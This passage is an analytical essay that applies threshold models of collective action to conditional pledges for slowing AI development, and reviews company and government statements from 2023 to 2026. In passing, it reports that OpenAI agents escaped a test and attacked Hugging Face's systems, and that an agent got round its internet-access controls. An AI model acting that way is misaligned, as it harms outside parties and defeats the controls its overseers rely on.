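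Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, used similar reasoning to explain sudden political change. In his model, people weigh the rewards and punishments for taking a side in public against the discomfort of hiding what they think. The opposition can offer its supporters more as it grows, so people who strongly dislike the government join early and those who dislike it mildly join later. Until they join, they look like loyal supporters of the government. Nobody can observe how large the opposition must be before each person joins, so nobody can tell how close the government is to falling.

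Kuran's main example is Iran. In September 1977, a CIA study called the country an island of stability. In December 1978, aides to the opposition leader, Ayatollah Khomeini, were still looking for a country that would take him when his French visa expired the following April. The Shah fled in January. Kuran expects revolutions to keep surprising people, as the title of his later article, *The Inevitability of Future Revolutionary Surprises* (1995), indicates. A poll could help predict them, but he points out that ordinary citizens have little reason to pay for one, since most of the benefit would go to other people.

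In one version of Kuran's model, change begins once people expect more than 20% of the public to back the opposition; in another, the threshold is 50%. In a third, no rise in expectations is enough to start change, because too few people want it. Public opposition can also stay at zero while private opinion shifts a great deal. A pledge count that stays flat for a year is therefore poor evidence that private opinion hasn't changed.

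### Ten states that would rather not go first

Suppose ten states are considering a limit on the largest AI training runs. Nine would accept it if at least 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 6, 9 and 9 others did, respectively. The tenth will never join, perhaps because it has prisoner's dilemma payoffs.

If each state waits to see enough others hold back before it does the same, none will go first and they will all keep racing. An outsider who sees ten such states racing may well conclude that none of them wants a limit.

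Now suppose a trusted holder asks each state for its number in confidence. The holder begins with all ten and removes any state whose condition isn't met:

1. The tenth state refuses. Nine are left, so each has eight others.
2. The two states that need nine others drop out. Seven are left, so each has six others.
3. The most demanding of the seven needs six others, so nobody else drops out.

These seven states support themselves, meaning that each has as many partners as it needs. A group of k states supports itself if every member needs at most k − 1 others. Groups of five and six would also support themselves here, but seven is the largest.

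The holder has found this group without changing anyone's preferences, paying anyone or threatening anyone. If the numbers are true, each of the seven prefers to hold back as long as the other six do, so none has a reason to leave. This is the best case for the information account. The pledge takes the place of a first mover, so it can work even in a group where nobody would hold back first.

The holder should announce all seven together. *Threshold Models* (2009), a set of course notes, shows how strongly participation depends on what people expect at the start. In its example of ten people, one of whom never joins, participation ends at nine if people initially expect five or more participants and at zero if they expect three or fewer. The ten states behave similarly. If they all expect a group of four, only three will join. If they then expect three, two will join, and after that none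 will. If they expect all ten to join, nine will, then seven, and the number will stay at seven.

### One changed number

Suppose the state that needs three others now needs eight, perhaps after an election. The holder repeats the steps. The tenth state refuses, and the two that need nine drop out. Seven states are left, as before, but one of them needs eight others and has only six.

When that state leaves, the state that needs six others has only five, so it leaves too. The state that needs five then has only four, so it also leaves. Each of the four remaining states now has three others, so the two that need four leave. The last two states each need two others but have only each other, so they leave as well.

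The number of states restraining AI development has fallen from seven to zero because one state changed its mind, even though the average number of other states that the nine willing states require to join has risen only from 4.9 to 5.4.

The remedy can be just as small. If the state that needs six others accepted five, six states would meet one another's conditions even without the one that changed its mind. A diplomat who knew how many others each state required could focus on that state, perhaps by offering help with inspection costs. Knowing only that the pledge had failed, the diplomat might instead spend months on the state that will never join.

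The method assumes that extra participants never make anyone less willing to join. *Threshold Models* gives the counterexample of a restaurant that diners avoid when it is too empty or too full. Similarly, an AI developer might hold back if a few rivals did, but race if all of them stopped and left the whole market open. Removing states one by one might then miss a group that works, or settle on a group that a member wants to leave.

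### What a bare total hides

Most pledges set the same condition for everyone. Suppose an organiser asks the ten states to sign "We will hold back if at least N others do," and each signs only if N is at least as high as the number of others it requires. The number of signatures then depends heavily on the organiser's choice of N.

| Others required (N) | Signatures needed | Signatures from the original ten | Signatures if the 3 becomes an 8 |
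|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | **5** | 4 |
| 5 | 6 | **6** | 5 |
| 6 | 7 | **7** | 6 |
| 7 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| 8 | 9 | 7 | 7 |
| 9 | 10 | 9 | 9 |

The pledge takes effect only where the total is in bold. The condition "if all nine others do" gets the most signatures, but it will never be met. Nine states sign it in both versions of the example, though one version contains seven states that could hold back together and the other contains no such group. Someone who saw only the total couldn't tell which version it came from.

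A total of seven is just as ambiguous, because seven states will act if N is six and none will if N is seven or eight. A total that barely meets its condition is also fragile. When N is six, the change from 3 to 8 lowers the count from seven signatures to six. That drop looks minor, but it stops the pledge from taking effect.

An easy condition can also hide support. When N is four, only five states sign, although nine would accept a limit on some terms. The other four aren't necessarily opposed to restraint, since they may just want more states to take part than the pledge guarantees.

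An organiser could avoid most of this by letting each signatory fill in the number: "We will hold back if at least ___ others do." The answers would show which groups were large enough to meet all their members' conditions, and how close the others came. The organiser could also choose N after seeing the answers, rather than risk the drive failing because of a wrong guess.

### Why signers may misstate their number

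Some signers won't know how many others they would need. Granovetter notes that thresholds are hard to measure before people act and depend on the situation. A minister who says "about half" may not have considered whether four others would be enough or six would be needed.

The order in which states joined earlier agreements offers a partial check on the thresholds they now claim. Granovetter describes a test of this idea by David Dozier, who used records of when women in 23 Korean villages began family planning. Dozier worked out how women's characteristics related to their thresholds in 18 of the villages, then used this to predict adoption in the other five. His predictions were much better than those of standard methods when the characteristics explained more than half of the variation in thresholds, and worse when they explained less. Some of the characteristics couldn't have been measured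 before adoption began, so the successes may overstate how well the method would predict adoption in advance. Still, if a state has been among the last to join every comparable agreement and now claims to need only two partners, the holder should ask what has changed.

Other signers will know their number and give a false one. A state may name a low number to look cooperative or to draw its rivals in. Aumann's objection applies again if the pledge isn't binding. Suppose the tenth state, which will never hold back, claims to need only two others. All ten states' conditions now appear to be met, including those of the two states that need nine others. When the tenth state goes on racing, those two drop out, leaving seven in the original example. In the version with the 8, none remain.

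A state may also name a high number because it would like the others to hold back without it. Such a state has no threshold in Granovetter's sense, since it wouldn't join voluntarily at any number, but it might accept a binding deal if the alternative was no deal. Suppose one of the seven states writes "9" to stay out of the group. If it is the state that needs six, the other six can still go ahead. If it is the state that needs five, the group shrinks to five. If it is any of the remaining five, no group is left and everybody races.

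No pledger can tell how risky it is to lie about their number without seeing the other numbers, so the holder should keep every number secret until the deadline and not let anyone revise theirs after seeing the rest. Secrecy also helps pledgers with audiences at home, where one party might see a low number as weak and another might see a high number as obstructive.

### What signing shows, and what silence shows

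Thresholds show what a group could do if its members meant what they signed. Whether they meant it depends on how easy it was to sign.

All the figures in the following example are illustrative. Suppose half of all governments truly favour restraint. They receive a pledge with a remote condition, such as a halt once every country has agreed to one. Signing is good publicity and probably commits them to nothing, so 90% of the supporters sign and so do 60% of the others. The chance that a signatory is a real supporter is then

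(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.45 / 0.75 = 60%

Before seeing the signature, a reader would have said 50%, so it has taught them little.

Now suppose that signing means admitting inspectors immediately. Some supporters are unwilling to go that far, so only 50% of them sign, along with 5% of non-supporters. The chance that a signatory is a real supporter rises to 0.25 / 0.275, or 91%.

| | Remote condition | Inspection now |
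|---|---|---|
| **Expected signatures from ten governments** | 7.5 | 2.75 |
| **Real supporters among the signatories** | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| **Chance that a signatory is a real supporter** | 60% | 91% |
| **Chance that a non-signatory is a real supporter** | 20% | 34% |

Both columns describe the same ten governments, of which an average of five favour restraint. A newspaper would probably report near-consensus in one case and failure in the other.

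Failure to sign is more informative when the pledge is easy. A government that won't sign the remote pledge has turned down easy publicity, so the chance that it is a supporter falls from 50% to 20%. A refusal to admit inspectors is weaker evidence, for the reasons given earlier, and lowers the chance only to 34%. An easy pledge is therefore better for identifying opponents, while a demanding one is better for identifying supporters.

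Suppose none of the ten governments favoured restraint and each decided independently. Eight or more would still sign the remote pledge about one time in six, but three or more would sign the inspection pledge only about one time in a hundred. Three signatures on the inspection pledge would therefore be much better evidence of some support than eight on the remote pledge. That evidence would be weaker if the three signatories were allies following one leader.

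An organiser can combine the two by asking every government both questions. Suppose every government that accepts inspection also signs the remote pledge. Of ten governments, an average of 2.75 would sign both, and each of these would have a 91% chance of being a supporter. Another 4.75 would sign only the remote pledge, and each would have a 42% chance. The remaining 2.5 would sign neither, and each would have a 20% chance. A government that signs only the remote pledge is thus slightly less likely to be a supporter than one that nobody has asked.

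These results depend on signing rates that nobody knows. If only 30% of the governments opposed to restraint signed the remote pledge, a signature would raise the chance of real support to 75%. Confidential interviews could narrow the range of plausible rates, as could checking whether earlier signatories kept their promises. The gap between stated and actual donations in the climate experiments suggests starting with a low estimate of how many signatories will follow through.

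### Interpreting "if everyone does"

A signatory that is certain someone will refuse reveals little by promising to hold back "if everyone does". The promise also doesn't show whether the signatory would hold back if most but not all of its rivals did, which is the situation it is likely to face.

A refusal is more informative. It may mean that the government would rather race than have everybody stop, but the government might also dislike the sponsor, object to the legal wording, or not have found time to reply. The organiser should ask for a reason before counting the government as an opponent.

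A pledge worded "if enough others do" is less informative than one that names a number and a date, because each signatory can decide later what "enough" means. A specific pledge is especially informative if the number is within reach.

### Ten small states and one leading developer

A simple count gives every signature equal weight. Suppose the state that never joins has 70% of the world's computing power for advanced AI, and the other nine share the rest equally. The group of seven would then have about 23%. "Seven out of ten states" would be accurate, but more than three-quarters of the capacity would be outside the pledge.

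In Kuran's model, people have different weights, so a lieutenant in the capital counts for more than a peasant in a remote region. A small but influential minority can therefore carry out a revolution. In a pledge on AI, each signatory's weight should depend on what the pledge is meant to limit. If it limits training runs, the weight might be a developer's share of advanced chips. A small laboratory with excellent researchers could matter as much as a large one if the pledge limits the publication of dangerous methods.

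Signatories may also give more weight to some signatories than to others. Granovetter describes a person who will join a riot once half the crowd has. In a crowd of 100, 48 people are rioting, including 15 of the person's 20 friends. If friends count double, the weighted share is 52.5%, so the person joins. A government may similarly give more weight to its main rival than to ten countries with no large data centres.

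Letting such a government name its rival may be better than asking it for a number. "We will hold back if the two largest developers do" is easy to check. As before, the holder can remove each signatory whose named partners are missing, and repeat this until no more drop out. But if ten governments name the same reluctant developer, its refusal will remove all ten.

### When a total is too high or too low

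People sometimes join in without wanting what the group wants. Granovetter cites interviews with delinquent boys, most of whom didn't think stealing was right or particularly want to do it. They joined in because they would have lost status by holding back. Similarly, Kuran notes that many of the Iranians who marched against the Shah had done well under his rule and had a lot to lose from a religious government.

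The order of signatures can help to detect people who sign mainly to fit in. The first person to sign probably means it, while someone who signs ninth out of ten may mainly want to avoid being the exception. But early signatories are also likely to feel more strongly than most, so it is risky to estimate the whole group's support from either the earliest or the latest signatures.

Organisers have reasons to exaggerate too. Kuran expects an opposition leader who senses hidden discontent to claim that almost everyone privately wants change. *Regime Change and Revolutionary Entrepreneurs* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2010) models a small revolutionary group that uses violence to change how widespread the public believes antigovernment feeling is. A well-funded pledge campaign could mislead people without violence, by recruiting 40 sympathetic officials before the launch and presenting them as a spontaneous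 response. Their support might be real, but it would be little evidence of what officials the campaign hadn't chosen think.

A total can also understate support. Supporters may be afraid to sign or may not have heard of the pledge, or its condition may be too weak for many of them. But an organiser who blames a poor result on such causes should be able to test at least one of them, for example by offering the same pledge with a higher N.

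### What to publish beside the total

The condition should appear next to the total, along with the number of signatures still needed. Readers also need to know what share of the relevant capacity the signatories control and which leading developers have not signed. Listing those who refused separately from those who didn't answer is also useful, since a refusal is usually more informative.

If signatories have each set the number of participants they require, the organiser can publish the size of the largest group that meets all its members' conditions. The organiser should also publish how many of those members are indispensable. In the example, the group has seven members and would end if any one of five left. Publishing the names of those five would be a mistake, because a government that wanted the pledge to fail would learn whom to pressure, and the five would learn that they could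 demand concessions for staying.

Signature dates help readers distinguish leaders from followers, and a record of what each signatory has already done helps more. For the ten states, an honest announcement might read: "Nine states have signed, and seven of them are ready to act together on their stated terms. Those seven have 23% of the world's advanced computing power. Two have already admitted inspectors. The state with the most computing power has refused."

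## What AI companies and their staff have said, and what they then did

No group of AI companies has yet signed a pledge that specifies a number of participants and a date. The evidence consists of open letters, interviews and essays. Most of these statements required little sacrifice from the people who made them, so they are informative mainly when compared with what those people did next.

### Shared worry without restraint

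In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, asked all AI laboratories to pause their largest training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its open letter, but no laboratory paused. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) argues that none of them could be confident the others would follow, which would make the failure to pause partly a result of what the laboratories believed about each other. At least one company head, Amodei (2026), gives a different reason. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause "made little sense back then", because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about making later ones safe. If that was his view at the time, he had no hidden support to reveal. Elon Musk signed the letter, and announced his own AI company, xAI, four months later.

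Demis Hassabis, then the head of Google DeepMind, did not sign. But in May 2023 he, Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence calling for the world to give the risk of extinction from AI the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. The organisers said that people found it hard to voice such fears, and that the statement was "meant to create common knowledge" of how many experts shared them. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told the New York Times that even people in the field thought only a handful of their colleagues were worried, when many admitted in private that they were. He was describing pluralistic ignorance, but as an organiser he had an interest in believing that support was hidden.

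The statement probably did correct some of that error. From then on, each of the three company heads knew that the other two took extinction seriously, and knew that they knew the same about him. Yet their companies went on training more capable models. This is only weak evidence against the information account, because the statement revealed a shared fear of extinction, not a shared wish to slow down. Amodei, for example, had that fear but did not want to slow down. An organiser who wants to reveal support for restraint therefore has to ask about it specifically.

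### The demand becomes conditional

In September 2025 Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's office in London. They wanted Hassabis to say publicly that the company would stop developing frontier models if the other major AI companies did too. The promise would have required nothing of DeepMind unless those companies stopped, but the strikers ended their protest without getting it. When an interviewer at Davos in January 2026 asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if every other company and country paused, he answered, "I think so."

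Hassabis's rivals learned something about his wishes from this, but he had accepted the highest possible threshold, so a single refusal anywhere would release him. A month later Anthropic raised its own threshold. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company had dropped a promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. That promise had a threshold of zero, since it applied whatever anyone else did. Under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company had probably been drafting the policy before Hassabis spoke, so the order of events proves little. But the new exception fits the payoff account, because it concerns what a company loses by falling behind.

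In the same essay as its conditional statement of June 4, Anthropic wrote that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates (quoted in Felstead). Anthropic's offer specified none of these, so a rival that wanted to accept it could not have known what it was agreeing to.

In March and July 2026, marchers repeated the hunger strikers' demand, addressing it to every major laboratory. By July, Hassabis and Anthropic had each said something close to what the marchers demanded, but neither had offered terms that a rival could sign.

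### What the signatures on "Pacing the Frontier" show

The employees' letter came out on July 28, 2026, about a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Unlike the researcher pledge proposed that May, the letter doesn't ask its signatories to do anything. They write that society "may need the option to buy time", and ask the US government to support work on the tools for doing so. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, as saying that "they don't want a pause".

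Some of the employees who signed the letter want AI development to stop or slow down. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented under it that people must coordinate to slow the race in order to survive. Another OpenAI employee, whose signature counts the same as Gao's, wrote elsewhere that she was "not in favor of stopping".

This vagueness helped the letter attract signatories. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi thinks the organisers were right to leave out the word "stop", because including it would have put off many signatories. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, welcomed the letter as progress but said it was worded too softly. He would have written that society may need the option to stop before automated AI research gets out of control. Fewer people would probably have signed that version, but each signature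 would have revealed more about the signer's views.

The first signatory listed on *Pacing the Frontier* is John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines. He commented that he had signed because it "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". He referred only to a possible need, and people can agree that they may need such mechanisms without agreeing to use them. He also wanted the laboratories to start designing them before the government got involved.

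The letter immediately made it public that Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta and Thinking Machines backed the same request, and OpenAI and Anthropic soon endorsed it as companies. This surprised some well-informed outsiders. Thezvi called it strong evidence that support was stronger than people had thought, and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo became more optimistic that the world would choose a careful path. But nobody had asked employees beforehand how many colleagues they expected to agree, so there is no way to tell whether the signatories had misjudged one another.

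On the evening of publication, Andrew Trask compared the number of signatures with the number of people who listed each company as their employer on LinkedIn. Thezvi reproduces his figures.

| Employer | Share who signed | Signatures | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| **OpenAI** | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| **Google DeepMind** | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |
| **All three** | 4.2% | 1,095 | 26,259 |

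These shares are rough. The staff figures seem to include recruiters and salespeople, who could not slow a training run. The Google row compares signatures from across Google with what must be DeepMind's staff alone, so it overstates DeepMind's share.

Even an exact figure of 4% would be little evidence of what the other 96% thought, because the letter had been public for less than a day. If only one employee in five had seen it by then, about a fifth of those who saw it signed. The 4% is best read as a minimum for the share who supported this particular request and were willing to sign it on the first day. It does not measure how many would give up work or pay to bring about a pause.

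The difference between the companies is also hard to interpret. Staff at Anthropic may be more worried. Amodei writes that many of its recruits joined because of some responsible practice. They may also have found it easier to sign after their chief executive had. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, raises the possibility that applicants who want to fit in at Anthropic praise a safety practice because they think the company wants to hear it. So some Anthropic employees may be exaggerating their support for restraint while people elsewhere conceal theirs.

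Anonymous signatures are slightly better evidence that people hide their support. In an early copy of the list for *Pacing the Frontier*, 267 of the 1,134 signatories (24%) withheld their names, even though the letter's request was mild and some of the most powerful people in the industry had signed it. Some may have feared a manager, and others may just have wanted to avoid journalists. An organiser could find out by asking anonymous signatories for their reasons.

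Thezvi observes that far more than 4% of the best-known people signed, and thinks the organisers concentrated on them. If so, the high share among senior staff partly reflects who was invited. Senior signatories can still matter disproportionately, because they influence training schedules and junior staff can sign more safely after them.

In November 2023, about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter demanding that the board reinstate Altman, whom it had just dismissed. They threatened to leave for Microsoft if the board refused, and Altman was back within days. The letter was a conditional pledge that its signatories could carry out themselves. Most staff already wanted Altman back, and reinstating him protected the value of their shares. The letter's success shows that AI staff can coordinate quickly when their wishes and incentives align. For many of them, the two would conflict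 over a slowdown.

### The endorsements of September 12

According to Berkowitz's timeline, the company heads endorsed a slower pace within a single day. Amodei published his essay at 10 a.m. Eastern time. About an hour later, Musk quoted it and wrote, "Dario is right." At 12:30 p.m. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". Hassabis wrote at 7 p.m. that the direction was correct but the details needed working through.

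They were agreeing to something fairly modest. In the first of Amodei's three steps, each company gives outside evaluators the same access as an employee so they can check its safety practices and report incidents. In the second, companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress. In the third, democracies seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. Amodei committed Anthropic only to the first step, and stressed that pacing does not mean halting training.

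By September, much of this support was no longer hidden. Hassabis had given his answer at Davos, Amodei had signed the July letter, and OpenAI had endorsed it. According to Axios, Altman had said on July 29 that he had discussed the "need" to slow down. Musk was the exception. Berkowitz writes that Musk had pointedly stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown. This overlooks the 2023 letter but seems right for the period since he founded xAI. Musk's rivals probably learned something new from his three words. They learned less from Hassabis's post, because three competitors had already spoken and his silence would have been conspicuous.

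Amodei says he changed his mind for two reasons. Since roughly the summer, AI systems had been speeding up the development of their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. And in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without being asked. Amodei feared that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. In the RAND model described earlier, both developments would raise the shared cost c, and a large enough rise turns a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. His rivals had watched the same events, so they could all have moved towards restraint at about the same time even if nobody had hidden a preference. This is probably the best explanation of the timing.

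Critics saw the companies' statements as commercial and political positioning. Congressional elections were 51 days away, data centres were unpopular, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on somebody else's terms. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, their statements were "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to shape rules to keep competitors out. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares this to drug companies designing an approval process so expensive that no generic drug could pass it.

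The objections continued after Amodei's second essay. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) quotes Sacks's argument that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of regulation but the makers of many small, customised models cannot. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, complained that Amodei had devoted pages to aligning AI and none to aligning the officials who would control it.

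Amodei's proposals would apply only to developers at or near the frontier, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Exempting smaller developers answers part of Sacks's objection, but it would not help a newcomer trying to reach the frontier. Safety advocates also reply that small models can be dangerous, especially ones that anybody can download and modify. On September 12, Altman said that OpenAI had too much safety work to do to sell shares to the public that year, which is also some evidence of sincerity. But a company head can fear the technology and also prefer rules that suit his company. Sacks's dare is useful because in it he names conduct that would be evidence against his own suspicion.

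### What the companies did next

OpenAI had started to hold back before Amodei's essay. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in part of its training, which OpenAI announced in August after the Hugging Face attack. In late September, according to the Press Trust of India, it paused training of its most capable models after an agent got round the controls on its internet access. Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked* reports that a few days later OpenAI decided not to release its latest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns. OpenAI attributed these steps to problems with its own systems and did not wait for anyone else to act. A company has reason to stop a system it can't control, whatever its rivals do, so these pauses don't favour either account.

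In September, Anthropic promised to work with embedded evaluators, and it has begun to do so. OpenAI made the same commitment on the day the essay was published. This is the clearest case of one company making a statement and a rival then making a matching promise, although evaluators observe development and do not slow it.

Anthropic went further on November 30, announcing that it had postponed pretraining of its next model, the long and expensive stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, from November to January. Amodei said the company wanted better security and alignment, and that no incident had caused the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Smaller research projects continued. Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, with more than 100 others to follow. It started a trial in which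 it waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one. Amodei wants a law requiring all frontier companies to wait 60 to 90 days.

He calls the six-week delay very substantial, because leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, it would have given up about half of it. Tech Trenches is unimpressed, noting that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month on October 26, as a risk to investors in the documents for its stock market listing. It also notes that the company released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the first essay, and two more models ten days before its shares began trading on November 19. But a false statement in the listing documents would carry legal risk, so the disclosure is a good reason to believe that Anthropic did postpone something.

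Google has shown no comparable delay in public. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker, a site hostile to Amodei's plan. But release dates are a poor guide to how fast Google or Anthropic is training, because a company may have trained a model released in October well before September 12.

The terms on which the companies offered each kind of restraint are more revealing than the dates. Ordered roughly from the cheapest act to the most expensive, they were:

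| Act | Who offered it | What others must do first |
|---|---|---|
| **Admit outside evaluators** | Anthropic, September | Nothing |
| **Delay pretraining by at least six weeks** | Anthropic, November | Nothing |
| **Limit the rate of progress** | Amodei, September | Companies in democracies coordinate, with government support |
| **Slow down or pause for a time** | Anthropic, June | Other frontier developers verifiably do the same |
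| **Support a general pause** | Hassabis, January | Every other company and country pauses |

The more speakers stand to lose by an act, the more they require of others. Both accounts allow for this, since even a developer with assurance payoffs needs more confidence when it has more to lose. But all the conditions concern what rivals do, and none of these people said they would slow down on learning what their rivals privately wanted. That suggests a count of supporters could help start negotiations but would not by itself satisfy the conditions for a long pause.

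If revealing support had been enough, the September 12 endorsements should have led several companies to slow down before anyone could enforce a slowdown. One company delayed one training run, citing internal reasons, and OpenAI's pauses followed its own incidents. The companies' conduct therefore fits the payoff account better, though eleven weeks is a short time to judge companies that plan training runs months ahead.

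Staff opinion may have changed more than the companies' conduct. Ya Libnan reports that in late November many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believed their most powerful internal models could no longer be released safely, and some wanted to stop training new ones. Amodei confirmed part of this reporting. If the reporting is right, at least some employees now want more than the July letter asked for. No survey or signed statement has recorded this, so the public is learning about it from journalists' sources.

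Some people outside the companies think Anthropic should go first on a much larger scale. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. The pause would be evidence of this because it would require a large sacrifice. He thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead. If China still seemed determined to race, he would favor resuming development as slowly as possible without losing the race.

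### Two declarations without penalties

Six company heads signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. They were Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. They accepted responsibility for the safety of their technology and promised to install safeguards, fix problems quickly and work with independent auditors. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026) notes that it sets no consequences for breaking it.

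Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, objected that the accord lets companies define what counts as safety. The AI critic Gary Marcus pointed out that it does not mention pacing, although several signatories had endorsed a slower pace 17 days earlier. Amodei views it more favorably and credits it with advocating steps similar to embedded evaluators.

The accord is very weak evidence of hidden support. It contains no promise to slow down and no condition about rivals, and refusing to sign would have meant snubbing the president, so nearly any company head would have signed regardless of their private views. The omission of pacing is more informative. Either the signatories did not ask for it or the White House would not accept it, and both possibilities would suggest that the agreement of September 12 was weaker than it looked.

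The Paris Call for AI safety and security, which France launched on November 9, commits companies to a broader list of measures: some independent testing, early warnings of serious incidents, and shutting systems down when they go badly wrong. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that ten AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere, joined alongside several governments. Google and Meta had not joined. The text published by the Government of the Netherlands, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), states that no country, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone.

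*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the Call lacks teeth. Florian Martin-Bariteau of the University of Ottawa told Global News that he had nothing against the Call's contents, but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up, because voluntary standards had not worked before (*Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*). This objection is the payoff account applied to safety testing. The Call could still help with beliefs if companies do share early warnings, since developers would then know more about each other's systems.

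Google's absence shows why an individual's words are a poor substitute for a company's signature. Hassabis had publicly endorsed a slower pace, yet Google did not join a less demanding declaration. The company may have objected to the wording or preferred to deal with its own government, whose accord it had signed. Anyone designing a pledge would still do well to ask each speaker whether they can commit their company.

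### What companies may lawfully tell each other

American antitrust law treats these statements differently depending on whether the companies have made an agreement. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Felstead explains that courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits against their harms, but automatically condemn a few kinds, whatever the reasons for them. These include agreements to limit output, which a joint pause resembles.

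A company that pauses on its own judgement, even under public pressure, has made no agreement and runs little legal risk. Anthropic's delay seems to be a pause of this kind. Separate public endorsements of a slower pace are not in themselves an agreement either, but they could become evidence of one if the companies then slowed down together in a way that made little sense for each alone.

A public conditional offer is legally riskier than an endorsement. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission brought a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, whose chief executive had told investors on a call that the company would stop undercutting its rival if the rival did the same. The commission treated his remarks as an invitation to collude, although the rival had not accepted, and Valassis settled. "We will slow down if you do" has much the same structure, so a company's lawyers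 may advise against saying it even if the chief executive means it. The shortage of precise conditional pledges is therefore weak evidence that company heads don't want restraint.

Asking the government to act is much safer, because American courts generally protect joint petitions from antitrust claims. This may be one reason the employees addressed their letter to Washington. It would also fit Amodei's remark that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support.

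Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities triggers pauses at other developers too. A formal agreement between the companies would carry the greatest legal risk. Separate contracts between each company and the same auditor would be easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still stop another's work, so a court might treat the contracts as an agreement between the companies. The commitment, notification, verification and penalties that would make a binding pledge effective would also prove that the companies had an agreement.

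Safety may not be an adequate defence against an antitrust claim. An association of engineers argued that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks courts might be more sympathetic to arguments about catastrophic risks to people outside any transaction. But a company that was eventually proved right could first spend years in court, facing claims for triple damages and lawsuits from individual states.

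He suggests that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could publish guidance on which pausing arrangements they would judge by weighing benefits against harms. The guidance would help, but it would not bind the states. Congress could remove most of the problem by requiring developers to stop when their models reach specified capabilities, since a company that obeys a legal duty is not conspiring with its competitors.

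## What governments have said, and what their signatures show

A government can order every developer on its territory to slow down, and the order would not break antitrust law. Its support for restraint therefore matters more than a company's, but it is harder to identify because people within a government disagree with each other.

### What it means for a state to want something

A state's private support can be defined as the terms it would accept if its usual decision-makers could decide in secret, knowing that the other side would keep to the same terms. Those terms can differ from the ones its leader wants. President Bill Clinton signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in 1996, but ratifying it required a two-thirds majority in the Senate, which voted against it in 1999 by 51 to 48. A foreign government that judged US support by Clinton's private views would therefore have been wrong.

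Agencies can disagree with their leader too. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, officials in Beijing think divisions inside the Trump administration led to the latest American limits on chip exports. This gives them a reason to stay on good terms with Trump himself. They seem to think either side could still decide American policy.

A government that favours a limit on AI may keep quiet to avoid contradicting an ally that protects it, or because a rival would ask for more in return if it knew the government wanted a deal. Its leaders may also fear looking weak at home. A government can have any of these reasons for silence even if it understands other governments' views well.

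### Leaks, memoirs, briefings and votes

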